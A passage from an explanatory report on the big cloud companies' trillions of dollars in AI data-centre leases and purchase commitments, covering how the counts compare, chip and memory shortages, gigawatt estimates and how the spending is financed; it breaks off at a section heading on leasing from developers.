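The energy contracts last much longer, up to 26 years. Alphabet leaves out power contracts that have no fixed or minimum amount, so it will spend more on electricity than its commitments include.

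Leases spread the cost over even more years. The leases Alphabet listed in June start between 2026 and 2031 and last up to 26 years, so its final payment could come as late as 2057. Meta's could come about a decade later.

If Alphabet's $130.5 billion of leases had an average term of 15 years, they would cost about $8.7 billion a year once all were running. Its existing leases, as of June, require payments of $3.9 billion in 2027. Alphabet's annual rent would therefore roughly triple, but the increase would still be small compared with more than $200 billion a year of orders.

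The pattern is probably similar for the five companies together. If 23% of all their orders were due within a year, as at Alphabet, they would have to pay about $440 billion over the next 12 months. The $1.3 trillion of leases, with an average term of 15 to 20 years, would cost between $65 billion and $87 billion a year once they had all started. That may not happen until the mid-2030s. Leases make up about 40% of the October count, but they will be a much smaller share of the cash the companies pay over the next few years.

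The $440 billion is probably somewhat too high, because Alphabet's figure includes open purchase orders, which tend to be short-term. A company that reports mainly long contracts will have a smaller share due in the first year. The estimate covers only what the companies had already signed, so it is not a forecast of their spending.

### How much of it is for AI?

None of the disclosures described here has a separate line for AI spending. In its filing for September 2025, Alphabet described its technical infrastructure as equipment "for ongoing business activities, including AI". The same data centre can train an AI model, answer search queries and store videos, and a company can move servers from one task to another after buying them.

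Commitments plainly not for AI are easier to identify, and they appear to be a small share of the October count. Even if Amazon's whole line for content, energy and software were unrelated to AI, it and Alphabet's content licences would come to about $103 billion, or 3% of the count. Meta's purchase contracts also include an unknown amount for consumer hardware. If that were a tenth of the contracts, which is a guess, the combined share would still be under 5%.

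Some leases will also be for buildings other than data centers. Alphabet describes its unstarted leases as "primarily related to data centers", and Reuters said the same of the five companies' leases as a whole. Amazon's figure may include some warehouses it rents for its retail business. But Amazon probably had less than $140 billion of unstarted leases early in the year, so warehouses are unlikely to make up much of the five companies' total.

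The growth in commitments helps show how much of the data centre spending is for AI rather than for ordinary search, video and cloud storage. Alphabet and Meta together had roughly $220 billion of commitments a year or so earlier, compared with $1.865 trillion now. Even if all of the earlier amount is counted as ordinary business, the increase makes up close to 90% of the present total. Ordinary demand for search and video did not grow eightfold in a year, so AI is the only plausible reason for most of the increase. The 90% is only a rough indication of AI's share, because some of the new equipment will still do other work and some of the older commitments were already for AI.

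## How does $3 trillion compare with other counts?

Banks, newspapers and rating agencies published similar counts in 2026, with totals ranging from $662 billion to more than $3 trillion. They all worked from the same companies' filings. Most of the differences come from which companies they included, whether they counted orders as well as leases, and how recent the filings were.

Counts by the Wall Street Journal and the investment bank Morgan Stanley reached $3 trillion in August, before Bloomberg's did in October, but they included chipmakers. The table below also has a figure for money already spent, from *AI Credit*, a report by the credit rating agency KBRA. "The five" are the companies in Bloomberg's October count.

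| Published in 2026 | Source of the count | Companies | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Moody's | The five | Data centre leases not yet commenced, end of 2025 | $662 billion, within $969 billion of all lease commitments |
| July | Moody's, update | Hyperscalers | Probably the same two measures, a few months later | Over $820 billion, within $1.2 trillion |
| July | Nikkei | The five | Leases and long-term purchases | $1.65 trillion |
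| July | Bloomberg | The five without Oracle | Leases not yet commenced and orders | Nearly $2.4 trillion |
| August | Wall Street Journal | The five, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX | Leases not yet commenced and orders | About $3 trillion |
| August | Morgan Stanley | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases, orders and guarantees | About $3.1 trillion |
| August | KBRA | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Capex, apparently over 12 months to June | $574 billion |
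| October | Bloomberg | The five | Leases not yet commenced and orders | About $3.2 trillion |
| November | Federal Reserve | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees, end of June | Over $3 trillion |

### Why the early totals were so much lower

Moody's counted only leases. Its $969 billion total was all the rent the five companies had agreed to pay, including $307 billion for leases that had already started.

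Ma describes all $1.2 trillion of the later Moody's figure as off-balance-sheet, with more than $820 billion of it for data centres still under construction. The $1.2 trillion is more likely an update of the $969 billion, because the $820 billion is 68% of the total, the same share as in the earlier figures. If so, nearly $400 billion of the $1.2 trillion is rent on buildings the companies already use, and their balance sheets include a liability for it.

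Different sources give consistent figures for leases that had not started. The total rose from $662 billion at the end of 2025 to about $820 billion a few months later, $1.09 trillion in Reuters' August count and $1.3 trillion in October, roughly doubling in nine months.

Nikkei counted purchases as well as leases, but its total of $1.65 trillion was about $750 billion lower than the one Bloomberg published the same month, even though Bloomberg left out Oracle. This is probably because Nikkei used filings from the March quarter, before Alphabet's orders jumped. Alphabet's contracts with more than a year to run were worth $72.5 billion at the end of 2025, according to Morgan Stanley research reported by Axios. They reached $707 billion in June. About $475 billion of that increase came in the second quarter, according to Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant.

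A rough calculation of the change between the two dates supports this explanation. If Nikkei's total included about $820 billion of unstarted leases, their increase to $1.09 trillion would add $270 billion. Alphabet's long contracts would add $475 billion, bringing the five companies' total to about $2.4 trillion at the end of June. Morgan Stanley counted more than $2.7 trillion for the same five, based on their latest filings in August. New orders at the other four could explain much of the remaining $300 billion. Meta's non-lease contracts, for instance, more than doubled in the first half of the year.

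Bryant's own total, from around the end of July, was more than $2.5 trillion for what he called the main hyperscalers. 董 mentions a total of about $1.8 trillion from two months before the Wall Street Journal's, which also fits a large jump when the companies published their June figures.

### How chipmakers took the total to $3 trillion

Morgan Stanley counted more than $3.1 trillion in commitments, including those of Nvidia and Broadcom, which design many of the chips that go into AI data centres. Both companies sign long contracts with their own suppliers and sometimes guarantee their customers' debts. The five hyperscalers accounted for over $2.7 trillion of the total, according to 观点网's *大摩：AI相关表外承诺规模突破3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the bank's report, so the two chipmakers added about $400 billion.

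Axios reports $1.1 trillion for the hyperscalers' leases and $1.7 trillion for all seven companies' purchases, which add up to $2.8 trillion. The other $300 billion or so is presumably guarantees and other financial support, which 观点网 says the bank also counted.

The Wall Street Journal counted nine companies, adding the chip designer AMD and the rocket company SpaceX. The nine had $1.2 trillion of leases that had not yet started and $1.9 trillion of purchase obligations, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's analysis. The $1.2 trillion was about four times the amount a year earlier.

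These numbers are almost identical to the October split of $1.3 trillion and $1.9 trillion, but the October figures cover only five companies. By October, those five had about as much on order as all nine had in August.

The Journal's leases also run slightly past June, because its $347 billion for Meta includes the leases Meta signed in July.

Morgan Stanley's figure for the five hyperscalers is a better baseline for measuring growth than Bloomberg's July count because it includes Oracle. From that baseline, commitments rose by nearly a fifth between the June and September filings, from a little over $2.7 trillion to $3.2 trillion. The addition of Oracle therefore probably accounts for roughly $300 billion of the $800 billion difference between Bloomberg's two totals, and growth for the other $500 billion. Growth could be somewhat larger if Morgan Stanley's figure includes guarantees, which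 Bloomberg probably left out.

The Fed published its total two weeks after the October count, but its figures stop at the end of June and cover the same seven companies as Morgan Stanley's. Lichtenberg reports more than $1 trillion of leases and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The Fed's total is a second count from the summer's filings, so it doesn't show that commitments did not change in the autumn.

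The agreement between these counts suggests that the arithmetic is right. It is weaker evidence about the commitments themselves, because an ambiguity in Alphabet's filing, for example, would affect every count.

### Why the comparisons with debt vary so much

Most of these counts are also expressed as a multiple of the companies' debt, and the multiples differ even more than the totals. The $662 billion of leases in the February report was 113% of the five companies' Moody's-adjusted debt, according to Lichtenberg. Nikkei's total was 122% of the debt on the books. The Wall Street Journal's was "about triple" what its nine companies owed on existing leases and long-term borrowing, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Trillions of dollars in AI spending not in the balance sheet yet*.

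Much of this variation comes from how each source measures debt. Moody's percentage implies debt of about $586 billion at the end of 2025. Morgan Stanley counted $770 billion of debt and leases on the balance sheets of seven companies, and the Journal's multiple implies about $1 trillion for nine. Nikkei used $1.35 trillion for five. Nikkei probably included liabilities that the others left out, because growth in borrowing during the year can't explain why its total for five companies in July was higher than the Journal's for nine in August.

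So a rise from 113% to "triple" does not mean that the burden nearly tripled in six months. The Moody's figure also excludes orders.

### What have the companies already spent?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $1.1 trillion on capex between the start of 2023 and the end of June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) attributes the figure to the Financial Times, which calculated it from the companies' earnings reports, and Deep News' *Tech Titans Surpass $1 Trillion in Total AI Investment* gives the exact period. Bloomberg's July count put the four companies' commitments at the end of that period at nearly $2.4 trillion, more than twice what they had spent on capex in those three and a half years.

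Spending has also sped up. KBRA's figure for seven companies is $574 billion, up from about $243 billion at the end of 2024. The four largest spenders account for roughly $510 billion of the $574 billion, or around 89%. The Wall Street Journal's figure for nine companies, about $600 billion over the past year, is consistent with KBRA's.

The four companies' combined forecast for 2026 rose from about $650 billion in February to about $700 billion in April, and by August the expected total was $745 billion. *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend 700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026) also reported in April capex of more than $130 billion for a single quarter. For 2027, Morgan Stanley expects the five hyperscalers to spend more than $1.2 trillion.

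The $745 billion is almost certainly the budget for all of 2026, although Tom's Hardware describes it as additional to the $1.1 trillion. The $1.1 trillion already includes the first half of 2026, so adding the two numbers would count that half twice and give more than $1.8 trillion. If the four companies spent at least $260 billion in that half, which is twice the quarterly figure from April, their total from 2023 to the end of 2026 would be $1.6 trillion or less.

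### Which of these numbers can be added together?

Past capex and outstanding commitments can reasonably be added together, because a server stops counting as a commitment when the supplier delivers it. For the four companies in the July count, $1.1 trillion of capex since 2023 plus $2.4 trillion of commitments gives a rough total of $3.5 trillion, though not all of it was for AI.

Commitments and future capex overlap because many of today's orders will become capex on delivery. Adding the October count to Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 would give $4.4 trillion but count many of the same servers twice.

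The overlap is probably a few hundred billion dollars. Alphabet's payment schedule suggests that about $440 billion of the five companies' orders fall due in the year to September 2027, and only part of that will be capex. On that estimate, orders already signed would cover at most a little over a third of the $1.2 trillion that Morgan Stanley expects the companies to spend in 2027. They would still have to order at least $760 billion more of buildings and equipment to reach that total.

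The October count is therefore a poor guide to capex in any one year. A company can have a huge capex budget but few commitments if it buys its chips a few months ahead, or large commitments but a small capex budget if it reserves supplies five years ahead.

### How much does double counting inflate the total?

Totals that include chipmakers can count the same money twice, a problem Bloomberg's mostly avoids. Suppose a hyperscaler orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia has promised $3 billion to the suppliers that will make them. A count covering both companies shows $13 billion of commitments, but the hyperscaler will pay only $10 billion, and Nvidia can pay its suppliers out of that. In Morgan Stanley's total, this double counting cannot exceed the roughly $400 billion that the two chipmakers contributed, and leaving them out removes it.

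The October count may still include a little double counting because Alphabet sells its own AI chips. If Microsoft or Meta ordered a TPU system, the total would include both that order and Alphabet's orders for the components.

Cloud capacity that the five companies rent from one another is likely to be a bigger source of overlap. The count includes this capacity twice only if the seller still has to build or buy it, because servers that are already running and paid for are no longer among the seller's commitments.

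Meta's contracts, worth about $420 billion, matter most here. Meta describes the sellers of its cloud capacity only as third parties, so the amount it buys from Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle cannot be determined from its filing. Some of the capacity may come from smaller cloud firms outside the five, whose own orders are not in the count.

An estimate therefore has to rest on guesses. Suppose half of Meta's contracts are for cloud capacity, half of that comes from the other four companies, and the sellers' outstanding leases and orders equal 80% of the price Meta will pay:

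$420 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = $84 billion

An overlap of $84 billion would be less than 3% of the October count. If Meta bought all of its cloud capacity from the other four companies, the overlap would double to $168 billion, or about 5%.

Purchases by the other companies would add to the double counting. Oracle, for example, has $19 billion of five-year commitments for what its annual report calls "cloud infrastructure assets", according to Advisor Perspectives. Even if another of the five were selling all of it, removing the overlap would lower the total by well under 1%. Correcting for all the double counting would probably lower the October count of $3.2 trillion by several per cent, which could bring it close to $3 trillion but not far below.

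### How large is it next to the companies' revenue?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together had nearly $470 billion in revenue in the quarter before the July count. Their commitments of nearly $2.4 trillion equaled about 15 months of revenue at that rate. The July count suits this comparison better than the October one because the revenue and commitments are for the same four companies at about the same date.

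Individual companies differ widely from the average. Meta's commitments were worth almost three years of its revenue and Alphabet's nearly two. For Microsoft and Amazon together, the figure was about eight months, partly because Amazon has a large retail business. Amazon's revenue was $200 billion in the quarter, more than three times Meta's, but it has to spend much of that on buying and delivering the goods it sells.

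The comparison doesn't account for when payments are due. The companies don't have to pay 15 months of revenue at once, and rent on some leases is due decades from now, when their revenue may be much larger or smaller. Over the next year, the five companies might have to pay for $440 billion of orders. That is a little under a quarter of the annual revenue of the four companies other than Oracle, and the share would be smaller with Oracle's revenue included. Revenue also has to cover wages, taxes and other business costs, so it is a poor guide to what the companies can afford.

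## What will the money buy, and why sign so far ahead?

In late 2025, a large AI data centre cost about $44 billion for each gigawatt of power its servers could draw, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and building permits. It estimates that $30 billion of this pays for computing hardware and the other $14 billion for land, construction, cooling and electrical equipment.

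Some published costs per gigawatt are lower because they are based on all the power a site can use, including cooling and other overheads. These add about 30% to what the servers draw, so the same cost is spread over more gigawatts and comes closer to $30 billion per gigawatt.

### What does a gigawatt consist of?

Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers, gives a similar estimate for data centres that use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports up to 3,557 racks of servers at about $9.1 million each. The racks therefore cost about $32 billion, or 69% of the $47 billion total.

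The estimates for power and cooling equipment come from the research firm Bernstein, as reported in the Investing.com article *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The last row of the table is approximate because it is what remains after subtracting Bernstein's estimated shares from Epoch's $14 billion.

| Part of the data centre | Share of the building cost | Estimate from |
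| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers, including chips, memory and networking | 68–69% | Epoch AI and Foxconn |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | Bernstein |
| Transformers | 5% | Bernstein |
| Cooling | 4% | Bernstein |
| Land, buildings and everything else | About 17% | Remainder |

Memory is a large part of server costs, but estimates of its share of capex differ widely. Servers use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) for data they are working on and NAND flash for longer storage. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked DRAM. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, estimates that DRAM and NAND will account for 47% of big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, puts the 2026 share at about 30%, according to Digital Today.

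TrendForce's figure for 2027 is hard to believe. The firm expects capex to grow by 50% that year, so every $100 spent in 2026 would become $150 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48, even though the companies are still expanding quickly.

### Why do companies order chips so early?

Few factories can make advanced AI chips. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that chip production had replaced power as the tightest limit on AI companies' expansion. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and it needs two to four years, sometimes longer, to build a factory. By May 2026, customers had booked all its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its most advanced, through 2028. They had also booked all the output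 of a planned Arizona factory before construction began.

TSMC receives only about $1.1 billion of the cost of a gigawatt, or 2.5–3%, according to Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon. Buyers could easily pay it more, but a higher price would not get a factory built this year. Google, for example, reportedly missed its 2026 production targets for AI chips because it had not reserved enough manufacturing capacity.

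Chipmakers have also been reluctant to expand. During the COVID-19 pandemic chip shortage, customers placed duplicate orders to secure enough chips. Manufacturers built factories to meet those orders, but some of the demand turned out not to exist. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on capex in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which limits how many chips they can make now.

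A binding multi-year contract addresses this fear by giving the manufacturer more confidence to build and making duplicate orders expensive for the customer.

### How short is memory?

Contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, followed by an increase of about 270%, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). Together, these increases would take the price to about six times its mid-2025 level.

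Prices for conventional DRAM, which also goes into phones and PCs, rose fastest in the first half of 2026. TrendForce forecast increases of 55–60% for the first quarter and 58–63% for the second, according to I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). It forecast 13–18% for the third quarter, as TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reported, and 10–15% for the fourth. If all four forecasts were right, the price at the end of 2026 would be three to three and a half times what it was a year earlier.

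The DRAM shortage can continue even as price rises slow. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that manufacturers were still restricting shipments. Industry sources expected supply from leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. That range probably refers to the supply left for some customers rather than total production, because DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research service, estimates that supply fell only 1–2% short of demand in 2026.

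Even a small shortfall can raise prices a lot. A server doesn't work without memory, so a buyer with a nearly complete $9 million rack will pay far more than usual for the missing part. CNAS reports that Meta plans to keep some older data centres running for longer because it can't get new servers fast enough.

The memory shortage could last for years. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. TrendForce nevertheless expects prices to level off, with quarterly increases slowing from 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 to 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

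### What do memory makers want in return?

Samsung plans to sell 60–70% of its DRAM and NAND capacity under long-term contracts, according to the Korean news report *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026). Samsung has signed five-year deals with five large data centre customers. People in the industry believe the customers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, the same five companies as in the October count. The contracts include advance payments and, for standard products, minimum prices.

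Micron, an American memory maker, has stricter terms. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said its older "long-term" agreements lasted only 12 months and were in effect handshake deals. Most of the new ones run until the end of 2030, according to 박's *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (2026). They are take-or-pay contracts, and customers have no contractual right to leave.

By the summer, Micron had signed 16 of these contracts, and 14 of them had a combined minimum value of about $100 billion. Customers had provided $22 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments, including $18 billion in cash. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that by late November Micron had sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance and its Korean competitor SK Hynix had sold out through 2029.

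Memory contracts like these probably explain part of the nearly $500 billion jump in Alphabet's orders in the spring of 2026. Alphabet's long-term supply agreements run mostly to 2030, like the memory deals, but Alphabet does not name the suppliers. Micron's $100 billion covers many customers, so Micron alone could explain only a small part of the increase.

In exchange, buyers get a guaranteed supply and some protection from price rises. Most of Micron's contracts set a minimum and a maximum price. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reported that similar limits were keeping some suppliers' server DRAM price increases below the market average in the fourth quarter. The minimum also protects Micron, because buyers would still have to pay it if the market price collapsed, as it did in 2023. Mehrotra said that even at the minimum price, Micron's gross margin would be well above any previous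 peak in the industry's cycle.

Price limits also affect the size of the commitments companies report. Suppose a contract covers a million memory modules at between $600 and $1,000 each. It would add $1 billion to Alphabet's total, which uses contractual maximums, but only $600 million to Amazon's, which uses minimums.

### Why commit to power and buildings years ahead?

The sites that Epoch tracked in 2025 needed 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. Getting large transformers, gas turbines or a grid connection can also take several years, depending on the supplier and location. Some developers plan to avoid waiting for the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply.

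A landlord or power company has to spend most of the money before the customer pays anything, so it wants assurance that the customer will keep paying. Long leases, residual value guarantees and take-or-pay electricity contracts provide that assurance.

These terms look expensive, but electricity costs much less than the servers that use it. Epoch AI has a model of the yearly cost of a data centre with one gigawatt of servers. It assumes that the servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly bill is then:

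1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

Foxconn and Rasgon both put the annual electricity bill for one gigawatt at $1.3 billion. Rasgon assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and at that price, using a full gigawatt all year would cost almost exactly $1.3 billion.

The servers and networking, by contrast, cost about $7.2 billion a year when the $30 billion of hardware is spread over its life at Epoch's annual rate of 24%, which includes a return on the money invested. Servers that waited six months for power would waste about $3.6 billion of hardware time, while power that waited six months for servers would cost about $0.3 billion under a contract that charged for all of it. Reserving power early therefore makes sense, even at the risk of paying for some that goes unused.

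### How many gigawatts is $3.2 trillion?

Dividing $3.2 trillion by $44 billion per gigawatt gives about 73 gigawatts of servers. Converting dollars to power is reasonable in principle. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the power used per dollar spent on AI chips has stayed roughly constant because energy efficiency and cost-effectiveness have improved at about the same rate.

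The two figures aren't directly comparable, because $44 billion is the cost of building a data centre, while much of the $3.2 trillion is for using one, through rent, electricity and cloud services. Renting a data centre for 20 years costs much more than building it, since the rent also pays the landlord's interest and profit.

The first four years of Meta's Hyperion lease cost about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. Epoch expects the site to have about 1.6 gigawatts of servers when complete, so if the lease covers the whole site, the rent is about $1.9 billion a year per gigawatt. Epoch's cost model gives a similar result, about $1.8 billion a year for the $14 billion of non-computing costs. Renting a gigawatt of computing power as a cloud service costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to a figure from the Dwarkesh Podcast.

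With these figures, the same gigawatt can add very different amounts to a company's commitments:

| How the company gets one gigawatt | What it commits to pay | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys the servers and builds the hall | $30 billion for hardware and $14 billion for the rest | $44 billion |
| Buys the servers, and signs 20-year contracts for the hall and electricity | $30 billion for hardware, $38 billion of rent and $12 billion of electricity | $80 billion |
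| Rents the computing power from another company for five years | $10 billion to $13 billion a year | $50 billion to $65 billion |

At $80 billion per gigawatt, $3.2 trillion would buy about 40 gigawatts. This is probably closer to the truth than 73 gigawatts, because rent makes up nearly half of the $80 billion and leases make up about 40% of the October count. The estimate is still rough, since the companies also build some halls themselves and the count includes orders unrelated to data centres.

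Higher memory prices lower the estimate further. Epoch's $44 billion figure predates most of the rise. If $5 billion of the $30 billion of hardware was memory, and its price has since tripled, the servers would cost $10 billion more without computing any faster, and $3.2 trillion would buy about 36 gigawatts instead of 40. Memory would then be 28% of the cost of building the data centre, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate. So part of the growth in commitments during 2026 may reflect higher memory prices rather than more computers.

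### How fast is capacity growing?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold, when companies were buying Nvidia's then-new H100 chips.

Power demand grows more slowly than computing because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch estimates that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If that holds for the chips companies buy, 2.5 times as much computing needs about 1.8 times as much power.

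Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, was the largest in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of server power. By November, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The ranking is uncertain because Epoch expects about a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

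Epoch expects much larger sites by 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would have about 2,263 megawatts, more than twice what New Carlisle has now. The five largest planned sites would together have about 9 gigawatts, so even 36 to 40 gigawatts would require many more campuses of that size.

### What do the commitments say about 2027 to 2030?

If the companies receive everything they have signed for, AI computing capacity will grow a lot. Including overheads, 40 gigawatts of servers would need about 52 gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, also including overheads. But some of the new capacity will arrive after 2030, since some of Meta's leases do not start until 2036. Some of the servers will also replace older ones instead of adding to them.

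Computing power is even harder to estimate from the contracts. Alphabet's filing does not separate chips from other equipment, and a gigawatt of 2029 chips should do much more work than a gigawatt of today's. Extending the nine-month doubling to 2030 would also be a mistake, because four more years at that rate would multiply quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, by about 39, and the contracts do not create the factories needed to make that many chips.

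For the next year or two, signing early mostly decides who gets the chips and memory, because the number of factories is already fixed. If one company reserves more, another has to wait. The contracts may increase supply later in the decade, since prepayments and minimum prices make it safer for manufacturers to build more factories.

Some of the earliest limits may be easing. Wei said in April that TSMC's supply would not meet demand until 2027. Shipments of the AI chips that Broadcom supplies to Google rose about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If chip production catches up, power could become the tightest limit again. The memory shortage will probably last longer. SK Hynix's chief executive has said it could continue until 2030.

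Construction can also fall behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater campus would be fully operational by September 2027. Epoch now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028, though Microsoft may have changed its plans rather than run into construction delays.

The cost of a delay depends on which part is late. If a data hall is late, the rent normally starts late too, but the servers meant for it may still arrive on time, and the company has to pay for them while they sit unused.

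## How are the companies paying for it?

The companies still fund most of the spending with cash from their own businesses, but that cash no longer covers all of it. Moody's expects the five companies and CoreWeave, a smaller firm that rents out AI chips, to spend $800 billion on capex in 2026, according to 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026). In the 12 months to June, the six generated $644 billion of cash after paying dividends. Without growth in that amount, they would be about $156 billion short, or about a fifth of the year's capex. They are covering the gap with bonds, new shares and deals in which someone else borrows the money.

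### Why did Alphabet run short of cash?

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent more cash than its operations brought in, leaving free cash flow at negative $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

| Alphabet, July to September 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Cash from operations | 42.3 |
| Capital expenditure | −51.4 |
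| Free cash flow | −9.1 |
| Cash from new notes (a type of bond) | 28.7 |
| Cash from new shares | 12.4 |

Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from investors, more than four times its shortfall. It also bought back no shares, after buying some back a year earlier. The extra cash will help in the fourth quarter, when Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion on capex to meet its 2026 forecast. If operations bring in about $42 billion again, free cash flow for that quarter will be between minus $21 billion and minus $31 billion.

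Part of Alphabet's third-quarter shortfall was due to timing. Operating profit rose 30%, to $40.6 billion, but cash from operations fell 13% because $17.4 billion went into working capital, which is money tied up in running the business, such as inventory and unpaid customer bills. Without that outflow, free cash flow would have been about $8.3 billion. Some of the cash should come back as customers pay and Alphabet sells its inventory. But if sales of its TPU systems keep growing, Alphabet will probably need to hold more inventory, so the outflow could continue for a while.

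Free cash flow over the 12 months to September 2026 was $19.7 billion, 73% lower than a year earlier. That total includes about $24.5 billion from the last quarter of 2025, while free cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was minus $4.8 billion. It will be negative for the whole of 2026 unless the fourth quarter is much better than expected.

### Do the other four still generate spare cash?

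Meta's free cash flow was positive in the first quarter of 2026, but Stanciuc reported in October that spending had since pushed it below zero. The rating agency S&P expects it to be minus $22 billion for the full year (Estrada, 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*), which would mean about minus $34 billion over the last three quarters.

Oracle was the first of the five to have negative free cash flow. In July, S&P forecast a deficit of about $42 billion for Oracle's financial year to May 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast (Quirke, 2026, *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*). Quirke described Amazon's free cash flow as only just positive at that point. Microsoft's had also shrunk a lot but appears to have stayed positive.

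| Company | Period | Free cash flow | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Quarter to September 2026 | −$9.1 billion | Reported |
| Alphabet | 12 months to September 2026 | $19.7 billion | Reported |
| Meta | Quarter to March 2026 | $12.4 billion | Reported |
| Meta | Calendar year 2026 | −$22 billion | S&P forecast |
| Oracle | Year to May 2027 | −$42 billion | S&P forecast |

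S&P expects Meta's deficit to grow to $71 billion in 2027 before shrinking to $39 billion in 2028, for a total of $132 billion from 2026 to 2028. Even this forecast assumes that Meta's business does very well. S&P puts Meta's capex at $140 billion in 2026 and $252 billion in 2028. Combined with the deficit forecasts, this implies that cash from operations will rise by 80% in two years, from about $118 billion to $213 billion. If cash from operations grew half as much, the 2028 deficit would be about $86 billion instead of $39 billion.

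### Bonds

Hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia sold $225 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026, nearly 11 times as much as a year earlier, according to S&P figures that Ma reported. S&P said they were on course to sell $400 billion over the full year.

Alphabet's debt rose from $23.6 billion to $98 billion in the year to June 2026, according to 张's *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*, a Chinese report on the company's guarantees. The notes Alphabet sold over the summer would bring its debt to about $127 billion if it repaid nothing.

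As a group, the companies can afford the interest so far. At an assumed rate of 5.5%, interest on $400 billion of bonds would be $22 billion a year, around 3% of the $644 billion in Moody's comparison. After five years of borrowing $400 billion a year, annual interest would reach $110 billion, or 17% of that $644 billion, so the companies' cash flow would have to keep growing for interest to stay a small expense.

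S&P found that hyperscalers were already paying a higher premium over risk-free bonds than before, because investors were growing wary of so much new debt. The US government is also borrowing heavily, with a deficit of nearly $2 trillion. Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the accounting firm RSM, said in July that demand for both corporate and government debt remained strong but that lenders would eventually charge more.

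### New shares

A company never has to repay the money it gets from selling new shares, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of it. Before 2026, Alphabet had not sold new shares for more than two decades.

Oracle has relied on share sales much more heavily for its size. Over the summer it raised $20 billion by selling shares gradually at the market price. In early November it sold another 86.2 million shares at $116 each, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). The price was 11.2% below the previous trading day's close. At that closing price, Oracle could have raised the same $10 billion with about 76.5 million shares, so the discount diluted its shareholders somewhat more.

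### Leasing from developers who borrow

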